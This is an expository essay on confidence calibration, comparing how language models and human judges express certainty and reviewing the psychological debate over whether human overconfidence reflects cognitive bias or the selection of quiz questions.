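# Should AI Confidence Reproduce the Systematic Miscalibration of Human Judgment?

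## Confidence, calibration and three ways of matching a human judge

Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1970s and have found systematic errors, the best known being that people tend to be too sure. Computer scientists now measure it in AI systems, many of which learned from human text or human judgments.

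*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment with both kinds of judge. In it, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and typed the probability that each cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormally high number of them is evidence of cancer. In one phase, some participants then saw the probability that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) had computed for the same cell. If a participant typed 80% and the classifier's figure was 65%, both answers would amount to "blast", but the participant would be more confident.

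Confidence here means the probability that a judge, human or machine, gives to an answer being right. A participant who types 20% for a blast has in effect answered "not a blast" with 80% confidence. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* describes two scales that psychologists use. On one, the judge rates a single statement from 0 to 100%. On the other, the judge chooses between two answers and then rates the choice from 50 to 100%, since anyone less than 50% confident should have chosen the other answer.

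Assessing a judge's confidence takes many answers, because nobody can tell from one cell whether 80% or 65% was the better number. If the cell is a blast, 80% looks better, but it would look just as good from someone who answers 80% for every cell.

### Measuring calibration over many answers

A judge is well calibrated if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those given with 60% confidence, and so on. The simplest measure of miscalibration is the overconfidence score, which is mean confidence minus the proportion of right answers. A negative score means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, giving an overconfidence score of 0.09.

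The overconfidence score can be 0 even when a judge is miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers, 50 with 60% confidence and 50 with 90% confidence. If 35 of the first group and 40 of the second are right, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the score is 0. But the judge's confidence was 10 points too low in the first group and 10 points too high in the second.

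Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

For the 100 answers, this comes to 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10. The result depends on the grouping. With all 100 answers in one group, ECE would also be 0. Michael and colleagues use ten groups of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100% confidence, while other researchers use fewer, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

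Errors cancel across people too. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had 502 Americans predict the winners of a week's American football games and then estimate how many of their predictions would come true. On average they got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%. But individual estimates were off by 15.7 points on average. Luck explains a good part of that, because with 12 to 16 games a week, even a forecaster who knew that every pick had a 60% chance of being right would miss by about 10 points. ChatGPT did the same task in nine of the weeks. It got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%, and its estimates were off by 9.4 points on average, about what luck alone would produce.

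All of this concerns the level of confidence. Discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, is a separate skill (psychologists also call it "resolution", "relative accuracy" or "metacognitive sensitivity"). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes one common measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, is overconfident on multiple-choice questions but has an AUC of 0.78, so a model can be overconfident and still discriminate better than chance. The judge with the 100 answers has an AUC of only 0.57, counting ties as half. Raising that judge's 60% ratings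 to 70% and lowering the 90% ratings to 80% would fix the calibration completely without changing the AUC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports

The judge could get an ECE of 0 simply by giving all 100 answers a confidence of 75%. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes the general point that a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative.

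The Brier score is sensitive to both skills. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A right answer at 60% costs (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and a wrong one 0.6² = 0.36. At 90% the costs are 0.01 and 0.81. The average over the 100 answers is

(35 × 0.16 + 15 × 0.36 + 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.195.

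With the confidences corrected to 70% and 80%, the same answers score 0.185.

| Confidence on the same 100 answers | Overconfidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90%, as stated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 70% and 80%, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
| 75% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

Miscalibration accounts for the difference of 0.010 between the first two rows. The difference of 0.0025 between the last two comes from the judge's ability to tell the groups apart, and it is small because this judge does so badly. Even the uninformative 75% scores better than the stated confidences.

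Why does the score improve when the judge moves to the true frequencies? Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the judge reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge can't change the last term. The term (p − q)² is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a judge who wants the lowest expected penalty should report what he or she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report has a lower expected penalty than any other. Many sensible-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a judge who believed 70% would do best to report 100%, because the expected penalty would be 0.30 instead of 0.42 for reporting 70%.

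Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. There are many such rules. The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened, so 100% confidence in a wrong answer receives an infinite penalty, compared with a Brier penalty of 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means choosing which mistakes matter.

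An honest person can still be miscalibrated. Someone who is sincerely 90% confident but right 80% of the time will keep reporting 90%, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier experiments in which proper scoring rules failed to improve people's calibration. Training a statistical model, by contrast, can adjust the model itself until its score under such a rule is as low as possible. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this pushes its probabilities towards the true frequencies.

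### Reading a model's confidence

With a person one usually has to ask. With a language model there are several places to look, and they don't agree.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D can serve as the model's confidence in each answer. For open questions, researchers let the model answer, ask it whether that answer is true, and take the probability of the token "true", a method called P(True). They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "probably" or "very high", which they convert to numbers. Finally, they can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Steyvers and Peters note that this last method resembles a theory of human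 confidence in which people feel more certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested three of these methods on the same models and exam-style questions. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, ECE was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with stated percentages and 0.45 with words. These figures cover all four options for each question, including the wrong ones, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the problem to how models express confidence, since they seem to have usable internal signals of uncertainty that their stated confidence often doesn't reflect.

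That would make token probabilities the better source, and often they are. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model had a lower Brier score by token probability than by stated confidence, although the scores for the large model GPT-4o were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. But Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in the three models where they could compare the two. They note that this comparison may be unreliable because their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C largely reflects that sentence. A claim about a model's confidence is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure it.

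Confidence can also show in behaviour. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) ran trivia matches between human teams and language models. The clues went from hard to easy, and either side could buzz in to answer. A model buzzed when its confidence passed a preset threshold. On a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed too early, answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited for more clues, answered correctly and won 10.

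### Copying the number, sharing the errors, fitting the user

Should the classifier's 65% have matched the participant's 80%? The question runs together three different demands.

A model's confidence can match a human judge in three ways. First, it can equal the confidence a person would have stated for the same cell. Second, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy can vary as it does in people. For instance, the model might show the hard-easy effect, in which the overconfidence score rises as questions get harder. Third, its confidence can fit the user, which means it works well alongside the user's own confidence. The test of fit is appropriate reliance, where the user accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The user can't see whether the advice is right and has only the two confidences to go by. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision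 Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives one formal condition for a good fit, called human-alignment, which requires that for any given level of user confidence, higher AI confidence never goes with a lower chance of the outcome.

The cell classifier comes close to copying human confidence without sharing human errors. Its makers trained it to predict the average probability that skilled annotators gave each image, after a statistical correction of their judgments, so its level of certainty is human-like. But it is right about 94% of the time, far more often than that certainty implies, which makes it underconfident. The novices were overconfident. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were at 10% or below, or at 90% or above. The difference is partly arithmetic, because miscalibration is confidence minus accuracy, and a model that matches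 people's confidence but not their accuracy can't have the same miscalibration.

A second classifier could be just as accurate but attach to each answer exactly the confidence a typical user would state. It would not fit the user as well. The user could learn from its confidence levels which cells people find hard, but needs to know which of the classifier's answers to doubt.

A model can reproduce the human pattern of miscalibration without matching human confidence levels. In one test, Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. For the narrowest margin, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. For the widest, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A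 cruder example comes from a drawing game in the studies by Cash and colleagues. Cash recounts in the Psychonomic Society's podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs* that Google's Gemini expected to identify about 12 of 20 sketches, got one right, and afterwards estimated its score at 16. People are often overconfident too, but in these studies their estimates tended to be better after the task than before. A user who relied on Gemini's later estimate would have been badly misled.

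A model can also fit the user without sharing human errors or imitating the user. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, built a card game to test fit on its own. The game draws one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant sees 21 cards from the pile, guesses the colour of the drawn card and states a confidence that it is red, then sees the AI's confidence and may revise. The AI is perfectly calibrated by construction, so it doesn't share human errors. Its confidence takes no account of the 21 visible cards, so it doesn't imitate the participant either.

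The groups differed in which cards participants saw. In one group the visible share of red was biased towards the AI's figure, and in another away from it. The AI's calibration was the same in both, but it helped less in the "towards" group, where the two numbers lay closer together. Among participants whose first guess was wrong, those in the "towards" group ended up with the better colour less often, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. This happened because their own confidence was less informative. In the "away" group, a participant who was surer of red than the AI was usually looking at a pile that was in fact redder than the AI's figure, so the disagreement was informative. In the "towards" group, when the pile was redder than the AI's figure, the participant saw too few red cards.

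## Overconfidence: a bias in the mind or in the choice of questions

The novices who judged blood cells were too sure of themselves, and so are most people psychologists have tested. The usual test uses general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, sum up the typical results of the 1970s. When people were 70% confident, they were right about 60% of the time, and when they were 90% confident, they were right about 75% of the time. Even when they claimed to be certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on those answers.

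Psychologists agreed on these figures but not on their cause. Some attributed the overconfidence to how people handle evidence. Others argued that people's confidence suits the questions they meet in ordinary life, and looks excessive in tests only because quiz writers prefer questions that catch people out. The answer matters for any AI system that learns from human confidence. If the first group is right, the system picks up an error wherever it copies people. If the second is right, it could copy them fairly safely on ordinary questions, as long as it was about as accurate as they are, and would go wrong mainly on hand-picked questions.

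*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) also distinguishes three things that the word "overconfidence" has covered. Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, overplacement is wrongly thinking that you did better than other people, and overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Overestimation and overplacement can point in opposite directions. If everyone gets 4 right on an unexpectedly hard ten-question quiz, someone who guesses that she got 5 and the others got 6 has overestimated her own score but placed herself too low. Moore and Healy report this combination on difficult tasks and the reverse, underestimation with overplacement, on easy ones. They report that overprecision is more persistent than either.

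The dispute over general-knowledge questions concerns overestimation and overprecision, which confidence ratings for single answers can't separate. Someone who is 90% confident but right 75% of the time both expects too many right answers (overestimation) and is too sure of each one (overprecision).

### Two biases: one-sided recall and neglected weight

Koriat and colleagues thought the error could arise because people judge the evidence badly, or because they judge it well but choose the wrong number to express how sure they feel. An earlier training study by two of the three researchers gave some support to the second explanation. People received feedback on their calibration over 11 sessions of 200 questions, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as if they had learned to adjust their numbers. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different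 content, so a poor choice of numbers was probably not the whole problem.

Their own hypothesis was that people who lean towards an answer rely on the reasons for it and neglect the reasons against it. To test this, they had volunteers answer ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Among the 68 people with usable responses, the overconfidence score fell from 0.091 to 0.028. Nearly two thirds of that fall came from a rise in accuracy, from 62.9% to 66.9%, and the rest came from a drop in mean confidence, from 72.0% to 69.7%.

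In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason in favour left the overconfidence score almost unchanged, at 0.094 instead of 0.098, as the hypothesis predicts if people already think of such reasons unprompted. Writing a reason against lowered the score from 0.074 to 0.052, and writing one of each lowered it from 0.067 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, although a separate measure of calibration improved significantly in the group that wrote only a reason against. The experimenters excluded 11 people from that group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, which fits the idea that contrary reasons don't come naturally but also makes the comparison less reliable. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers had difficulty replicating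 the effect.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a different bias in 1992. Tversky writes in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) that people focus on the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and pay too little attention to its weight (how much it can be trusted). For example, a glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate has a lot of strength but little weight.

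Coin tosses make the distinction exact. Suppose you know that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time but not which side. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

odds that heads is the favoured side = 1.5^(number of heads − number of tails).

Four heads and one tail give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Eighteen heads and fifteen tails give the same probability. But the first sample is 80% heads and the second only 55%, so the first looks much more convincing. In an earlier report on the same research (Tversky, 1990, in *Decision Under Conflict*), people were overconfident about small, lopsided samples and underconfident about large samples that were closer to even, which is the pattern that neglect of weight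 would produce.

This account also explains underconfidence, which one-sided recall doesn't. In one study in Tversky's 1990 report, 111 undergraduates gave probabilities for 12 future events, such as whether *The Cosby Show* would top the television ratings in the next two weeks. They were 77% confident and 62% right. In another, 60 Stanford students predicted which of two statements they would choose if given an opinion poll later. They were 81% confident and 87% right. Tversky's explanation is that people have a great deal of evidence about themselves but form only a moderate impression from it, while they form strong impressions of other future events from little evidence.

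The first of these studies provides weaker evidence than one would expect from 111 participants, because they all judged the same 12 events. If most of them made the same predictions, two surprising outcomes would have lowered the group's accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

### How a football team can produce 91% confidence

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) presents the best-known ecological model. It assumes that people are good judges of how reliable their knowledge is, provided that the questions fairly represent the environment in which they acquired it. The model applies to quick, spontaneous confidence, not to confidence reached after long reflection.

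Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of being asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. A person first tries to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Elementary logic can also settle a question. Someone asked whether a car with the letter P comes from Poland or Portugal can work out that it is Portugal if they know that Polish cars carry PL. Memory sometimes fails, so some of these "certain" answers will be wrong. By the estimate of one study they cite, people settled about 19% of its general-knowledge questions directly, from memory or by logic.

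For the rest, people have to infer the answer from something else they know. According to the theory, they think of a reference class, a set of similar things from their own experience, here perhaps all German cities. Some facts about the cities in that class go along with size and can serve as cues. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the league of the 18 best German teams, because larger cities are more likely to have one.

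How good is this cue? One can take every pair of cities in which one has a team and the other doesn't, and count how often the city with the team is larger. For West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the answer was 91% in the 1988/89 season. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this true frequency the cue's ecological validity. The person's own sense of it, learned from experience, is the cue validity:

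cue validity = p(a is larger, given that a has the feature and b lacks it, within the reference class).

People try the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue is usable only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For each city, the person may know that it has the feature, know that it lacks it, or not know, so there are nine combinations for a pair of cities, and only two of them help. The Bundesliga cue fails for Heidelberg and Bonn because neither city had a team. The person then considers whether one city is a state capital, whether one is in the industrial Ruhr area and the other in rural Bavaria, whether one has a shorter licence plate code, and whether only one is familiar. These cues also fail. Eventually the person may remember that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. That cue is usable but not very valid, because Bonn was much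 smaller than capitals like London or Paris.

The person stops searching at the first usable cue, chooses the answer it favours, and reports the cue's validity as their confidence. If no cue is usable, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

A person who used the football cue would therefore be 91% confident and, on a random sample of the pairs it applies to, 91% right. That person would be perfectly calibrated using only one fact. This depends on cue validities matching ecological validities, which Gigerenzer and colleagues admit is a "bold assumption". They support it with research suggesting that people often keep good track of how often things happen, with little conscious effort.

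On this account, overconfidence comes mostly from how quiz writers choose questions. They may well ask whether New York or Rome lies farther north, because almost everyone gets it wrong (it's Rome), but they are unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome. The football cue will mislead people on about 9 of every 100 pairs of cities to which it applies. If a quiz writer used all 9 of those pairs and only 11 of the others, sensible people would be 91% confident on the 20 questions but only 55% right. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that textbook pictures of visual illusions probably produce the most extreme overconfidence, yet nobody concludes from them that eyesight is generally unreliable.

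Earlier researchers had considered whether trick questions explained overconfidence and decided that they didn't. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, only 4.8% of answers correctly identified whether most of the world's cacao came from Africa or South America. Extreme overconfidence was much less common on questions that weren't deceptive, but it still appeared. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that the whole set must be a fair sample of some population of questions, which removing the obvious tricks doesn't ensure. They could find no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that had defined such a population and drawn from it at random.

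### Eighty students and 300 pairs of cities

The first experiment used all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger and how confident they were, on a scale from 50 to 100%. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an older study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

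The students were clearly overconfident on the general-knowledge questions, a selected sample, but the same students were not overconfident on the city pairs, a representative sample. On the general-knowledge questions, their mean confidence was 66.7% and their accuracy was 52.9%, an overconfidence score of 0.138. On the city pairs, their mean confidence was 70.8% and their accuracy was 71.7%, a score of −0.009.

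On the city pairs, they were still somewhat overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and the two errors cancelled out. Of the answers they called certain, 90.8% were right, compared with 72.4% on the selected questions.

The experimenters also tried two standard remedies for overconfidence. They warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and they promised half of the students a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in the group. The warning had no detectable effect on confidence. The prize raised confidence slightly but did not improve accuracy. Changing the questions had a much larger effect than either remedy.

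City sizes are a narrower subject than general knowledge, which might have explained the difference. To check, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and found much the same overconfidence. This shows that people can be overconfident about cities, but it can't show whether selection or difficulty is responsible, because the researchers selected these questions by how many people got them wrong.

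The students had one more task. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of those 50 they had answered correctly. Adding up the confidence ratings gives a second estimate of the same number, and the two can be compared with the truth:

| Out of 50 questions | Right answers implied by confidence ratings | Actual right answers | Students' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (selected) | 33 | 26 | 25 |
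| City pairs (representative) | 35 | 36 | 27 |

On the selected questions, the students' confidence ratings were much too high, but their direct estimates of their scores were only about 1 too low. On the city pairs, the ratings were about right and the direct estimates were about 9 too low, with 71 of the 80 students underestimating their score. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the gap between the two kinds of judgment the confidence-frequency effect, and their theory predicted its direction in both sets.

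This happens because people use a different reference class for each task. When they answer a question about two cities, they think of cities. When they estimate their score, they think of other quizzes they have taken, which tend to include trick questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves him an untypical bottle. The taster can be fairly sure about each glass and still expect to get several wrong. If the friend switches to a random selection without telling him, he will do better than he expects. Similarly, the general-knowledge questions were as tricky as the students had learned to expect, while the city pairs were fairer.

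The students' own estimates hardly differed between the two sets, at about 25 and 27, although they got about 9 more right on the city pairs. This fits the idea that they relied on a general expectation about quizzes instead of keeping score. In a second experiment with 97 new students, the estimates differed more between the sets. Students who judged blocks of 50 estimated that they got about 52% of the selected questions and 64% of the city pairs right, while the true figures were about 57% and 75%. The main results were similar, with overconfidence scores of 0.154 on the selected set and 0.028 on the representative city pairs. Among students who estimated their score after every two questions instead of every 50, the gap between confidence ratings and estimated scores was 6.9 points instead of 18.9 on the selected set, and 3.3 instead of 15.7 on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues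 attribute this to memory, because people can still recall and use their confidence ratings after two questions. If people merely used the two scales differently, the gap should have stayed the same.

If confidence is a probability, the gap between students' confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many they got right is itself an error. The expected number of right answers equals the sum of the probabilities of the individual answers, whether or not the answers depend on each other. A student whose ratings for 50 city pairs add up to 35 and who expects 27 right answers therefore holds two beliefs that can't both be correct. In interviews after the second experiment, most students said that they had been certain of each answer they marked 100%, but they also knew that some of those answers would be wrong, without knowing which. Gigerenzer and colleagues would resist the conclusion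 that this is an error. They note that many statisticians apply probability only to long-run frequencies and not to single events, and on that view a confidence rating can't conflict with a frequency. But anyone who treats confidence as a probability, as scoring rules do, can't make this objection. A developer who wanted an AI system to copy human confidence would have to decide which of the two human judgments to copy.

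### Were the city questions merely easier?

Griffin and Tversky objected that, given the hard-easy effect, difficulty alone could account for the whole result. The students got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) describe this objection in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, which reviews the debate from the ecological side.

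Griffin and Tversky also tested people on random pairs of US states. Participants judged which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. They were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, and their mean confidence was higher. Later studies with hard questions also found overconfidence (Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky, 1996; Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell, 1996; Budescu, Wallsten and Au, 1997). In a 1997 commentary, the psychologist Gideon Keren considered the matter settled, since overconfidence had appeared even with carefully randomised questions.

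These results do count against the theory of probabilistic mental models. If a topic is hard because people lack good cues, their confidence should fall towards 50% along with their accuracy. If their confidence doesn't fall, they must be overrating their cues.

A defender of the theory can answer that it predicts good calibration only in environments that people know well, and few people have much experience of voting rates by state. This is fair, since Gigerenzer and colleagues made familiarity a condition from the start. But the condition makes the theory harder to test. Unless someone specifies beforehand which environments count as familiar, a defender can dismiss any finding of overconfidence by calling the environment unfamiliar.

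Juslin and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect statistically. On a confidence scale that starts at 50%, people who are right half of the time can appear well calibrated or overconfident, but not underconfident. When Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own data for this and one other statistical effect, little of the hard-easy effect remained.

There is also evidence that difficulty can't fully explain overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of upcoming basketball games. The games were harder, but people were less overconfident about them. This fits the ecological view, because nobody can select games for their surprising results before they are played. But that explanation doesn't fit well with Tversky's 12 future events, about which people were very overconfident,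 though 12 events is a small sample.

Separating the effect of question selection from that of difficulty requires many samples of questions, and by 1998 there were enough. Juslin and colleagues collected 130 from studies that used two-answer general-knowledge questions and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They classed a sample as representative only if the study explicitly said its questions were drawn at random from a defined population, and classed all others as selected.

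| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Overconfidence score at a matched accuracy of 65% | 0.10 (29 samples) | 0.05 (12 samples) |

Mean confidence was the same on the selected and representative questions, although people did worse on the selected ones. Ecological models predict this if people carry their ordinary confidence into an unusually tricky test. An AI system that reproduced this confidence with human accuracy would be overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and by 1 point on the representative ones, even though it copied people equally well on both.

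The last row of the table addresses Griffin and Tversky's objection. Juslin and colleagues compared each representative sample with an accuracy below 70% to selected samples with the same accuracy. Overconfidence was twice as high in the selected samples, so difficulty can't explain all of the difference. But random sampling didn't eliminate overconfidence at this level of difficulty, since 0.05 remained in the representative samples (95% confidence interval ±0.02).

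The comparison has some weaknesses. The matched group contains only 12 representative samples. Of the 35 representative samples in total, 17 came from the reviewers' own laboratory, and the studies differed in many other ways, as the reviewers acknowledge. They checked whether the mix of Swedish and American participants could explain the result and concluded that it couldn't. Their strict definition of a representative sample probably works against their result, if anything, because some of the "selected" samples may have been close to random.

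Juslin and colleagues also argue that if people process information in a way that makes them overconfident, the overconfidence should show up at most levels of difficulty. Among studies with representative questions and accuracy above 75%, they found none with significant overconfidence. This is evidence against one-sided recall as a general explanation, because people who habitually ignore contrary reasons should be overconfident on easy questions too. It is much weaker evidence against Griffin and Tversky's account, which predicts underconfidence when the evidence is plentiful but not striking. The statistical correction, if it holds up, would threaten their account because it removes most of the hard-easy effect that the account was meant to explain.

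### Later evidence on both sides

The finding about selected and representative questions has held up better than the theory that inspired it. Juslin and colleagues say their review doesn't confirm the specific mechanisms in ecological models, such as the effortless recording of frequencies. *Probabilistic Mental Models* lists other open questions, including which reference class people use when several would fit and whether they try their cues in order of validity. A later critique, *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models* (2008), argues that many of the theory's assumptions are questionable given the available data. People might still be well calibrated on representative questions for some other reason, such as combining several cues.

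The review also did not rule out biases in the mind. Harvey (1997) had already concluded that no single theory adequately explained the many influences on confidence, and experiments by Sieck and colleagues show why a purely ecological account is probably incomplete. Sieck and colleagues suspected that people show what they call option fixation, in which they settle early on the answer that seems more familiar, explain to themselves why it is true, and never properly consider the other one.

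In their first experiment, 184 students answered 30 questions about personal finance. One asked which kind of car insurance pays for damage to your own car after an accident that you caused. The right answer is collision insurance, and a tempting wrong answer is liability insurance. Some students rated their confidence with both answers in view. Others rated each answer separately, as if it were the only one on offer, and said how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100%. The researchers then converted the two separate ratings into a single confidence:

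confidence in A = rating of A / (rating of A + rating of B).

For example, a student who gave collision insurance 90% and liability insurance 40% would end up with a confidence of 90/130, or 69%.

Rating the answers separately lowered confidence but did not significantly change accuracy, so overconfidence fell. The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts no such drop, because it holds that a single cue determines both the choice and the confidence, however the researcher asks.

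The formula raises confidence whenever the two ratings add up to less than 100%, so it does not guarantee the result by itself. The wrong answers give a second reason to think that the students were judging differently. Each question came with either a more or a less plausible wrong answer, and confidence should be lower when the wrong answer is more plausible. Among students who first chose an answer, this difference in confidence was much larger with separate ratings (an effect size of 0.67) than with the usual method (0.15). Lowering every rating by the same amount would not have had that effect.

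However, the finance questions came from an existing test for high-school students, and the researchers chose the incorrect options because they were plausible. The ecological camp would consider this a selected sample. The experiment is good evidence that the way people think adds to their overconfidence on such questions, but it doesn't show that they would be overconfident on a random sample of the financial questions they face in life.

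Almost all of this evidence comes from factual questions with two answers, so Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion to such questions. They leave open whether people are biased when they judge themselves, such as when they rate their own chances of misfortune as lower than those of their peers. They also note that people are more overconfident when they have to give a range that probably contains an unknown quantity, which is a test of overprecision. Their group attributed most of that extra overconfidence to random variation in people's judgments, but also found a modest bias, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it.

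## The hard-easy effect and why almost every judge shows it

Part of the hard-easy effect would appear in an unbiased judge's data, and some of it would appear even if the judge were perfect. Griffin and Tversky, however, treat the effect as a fact about human judgment when they object that the German-city questions were merely easier.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the effect in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments behind it. Across 16 experiments with two-answer questions, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were more confident on easier questions (the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy was 0.91), but they didn't adjust enough for difficulty. Their confidence was far above their accuracy on the hardest questions and below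 it on the easiest.

The researchers also checked whether mixing hard and easy questions in the same test affected people's judgments. They gave 50 hard questions to 48 people and 50 easy ones to 45 others, and got essentially the same results as when they had taken the hard and easy questions from a longer test.

Overconfidence turns into underconfidence as questions get easier. Juslin and colleagues put the crossover at about 75% correct answers in the 1977 data. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) quote their earlier estimate of "approximately 80%" in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* Both figures are near the middle of the 50% to 100% scale, which hints at one of the statistical explanations.

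### Slips at the ends of the scale

People don't always give the same number when they feel equally sure. Someone who feels 75% sure may write 70% on one question and 80% on another, and over many questions these errors cancel out. They can't cancel out at the ends of the scale, because someone who is certain can only err below 100% and someone who is guessing can only err above 50%.

Suppose that people report their confidence correctly half of the time and are otherwise off by 10 points. If they guess on every question of a test, they get 50% right and their mean confidence is 55%. If they know every answer, they get 100% right and their mean confidence is 95%. They look overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one, although their feelings of certainty were accurate on both. The change from overconfidence to underconfidence comes near the middle of the scale, at 75%.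 On four-option questions, where confidence runs from 25% to 100%, the same reasoning would put it nearer 62.5%.

In the extreme case, a participant ignores the questions and picks confidence ratings at random. Merkle mentions the occasional undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. If such a person's ratings are spread evenly over the scale, their mean confidence will be about 75% on every test, which is too high when accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

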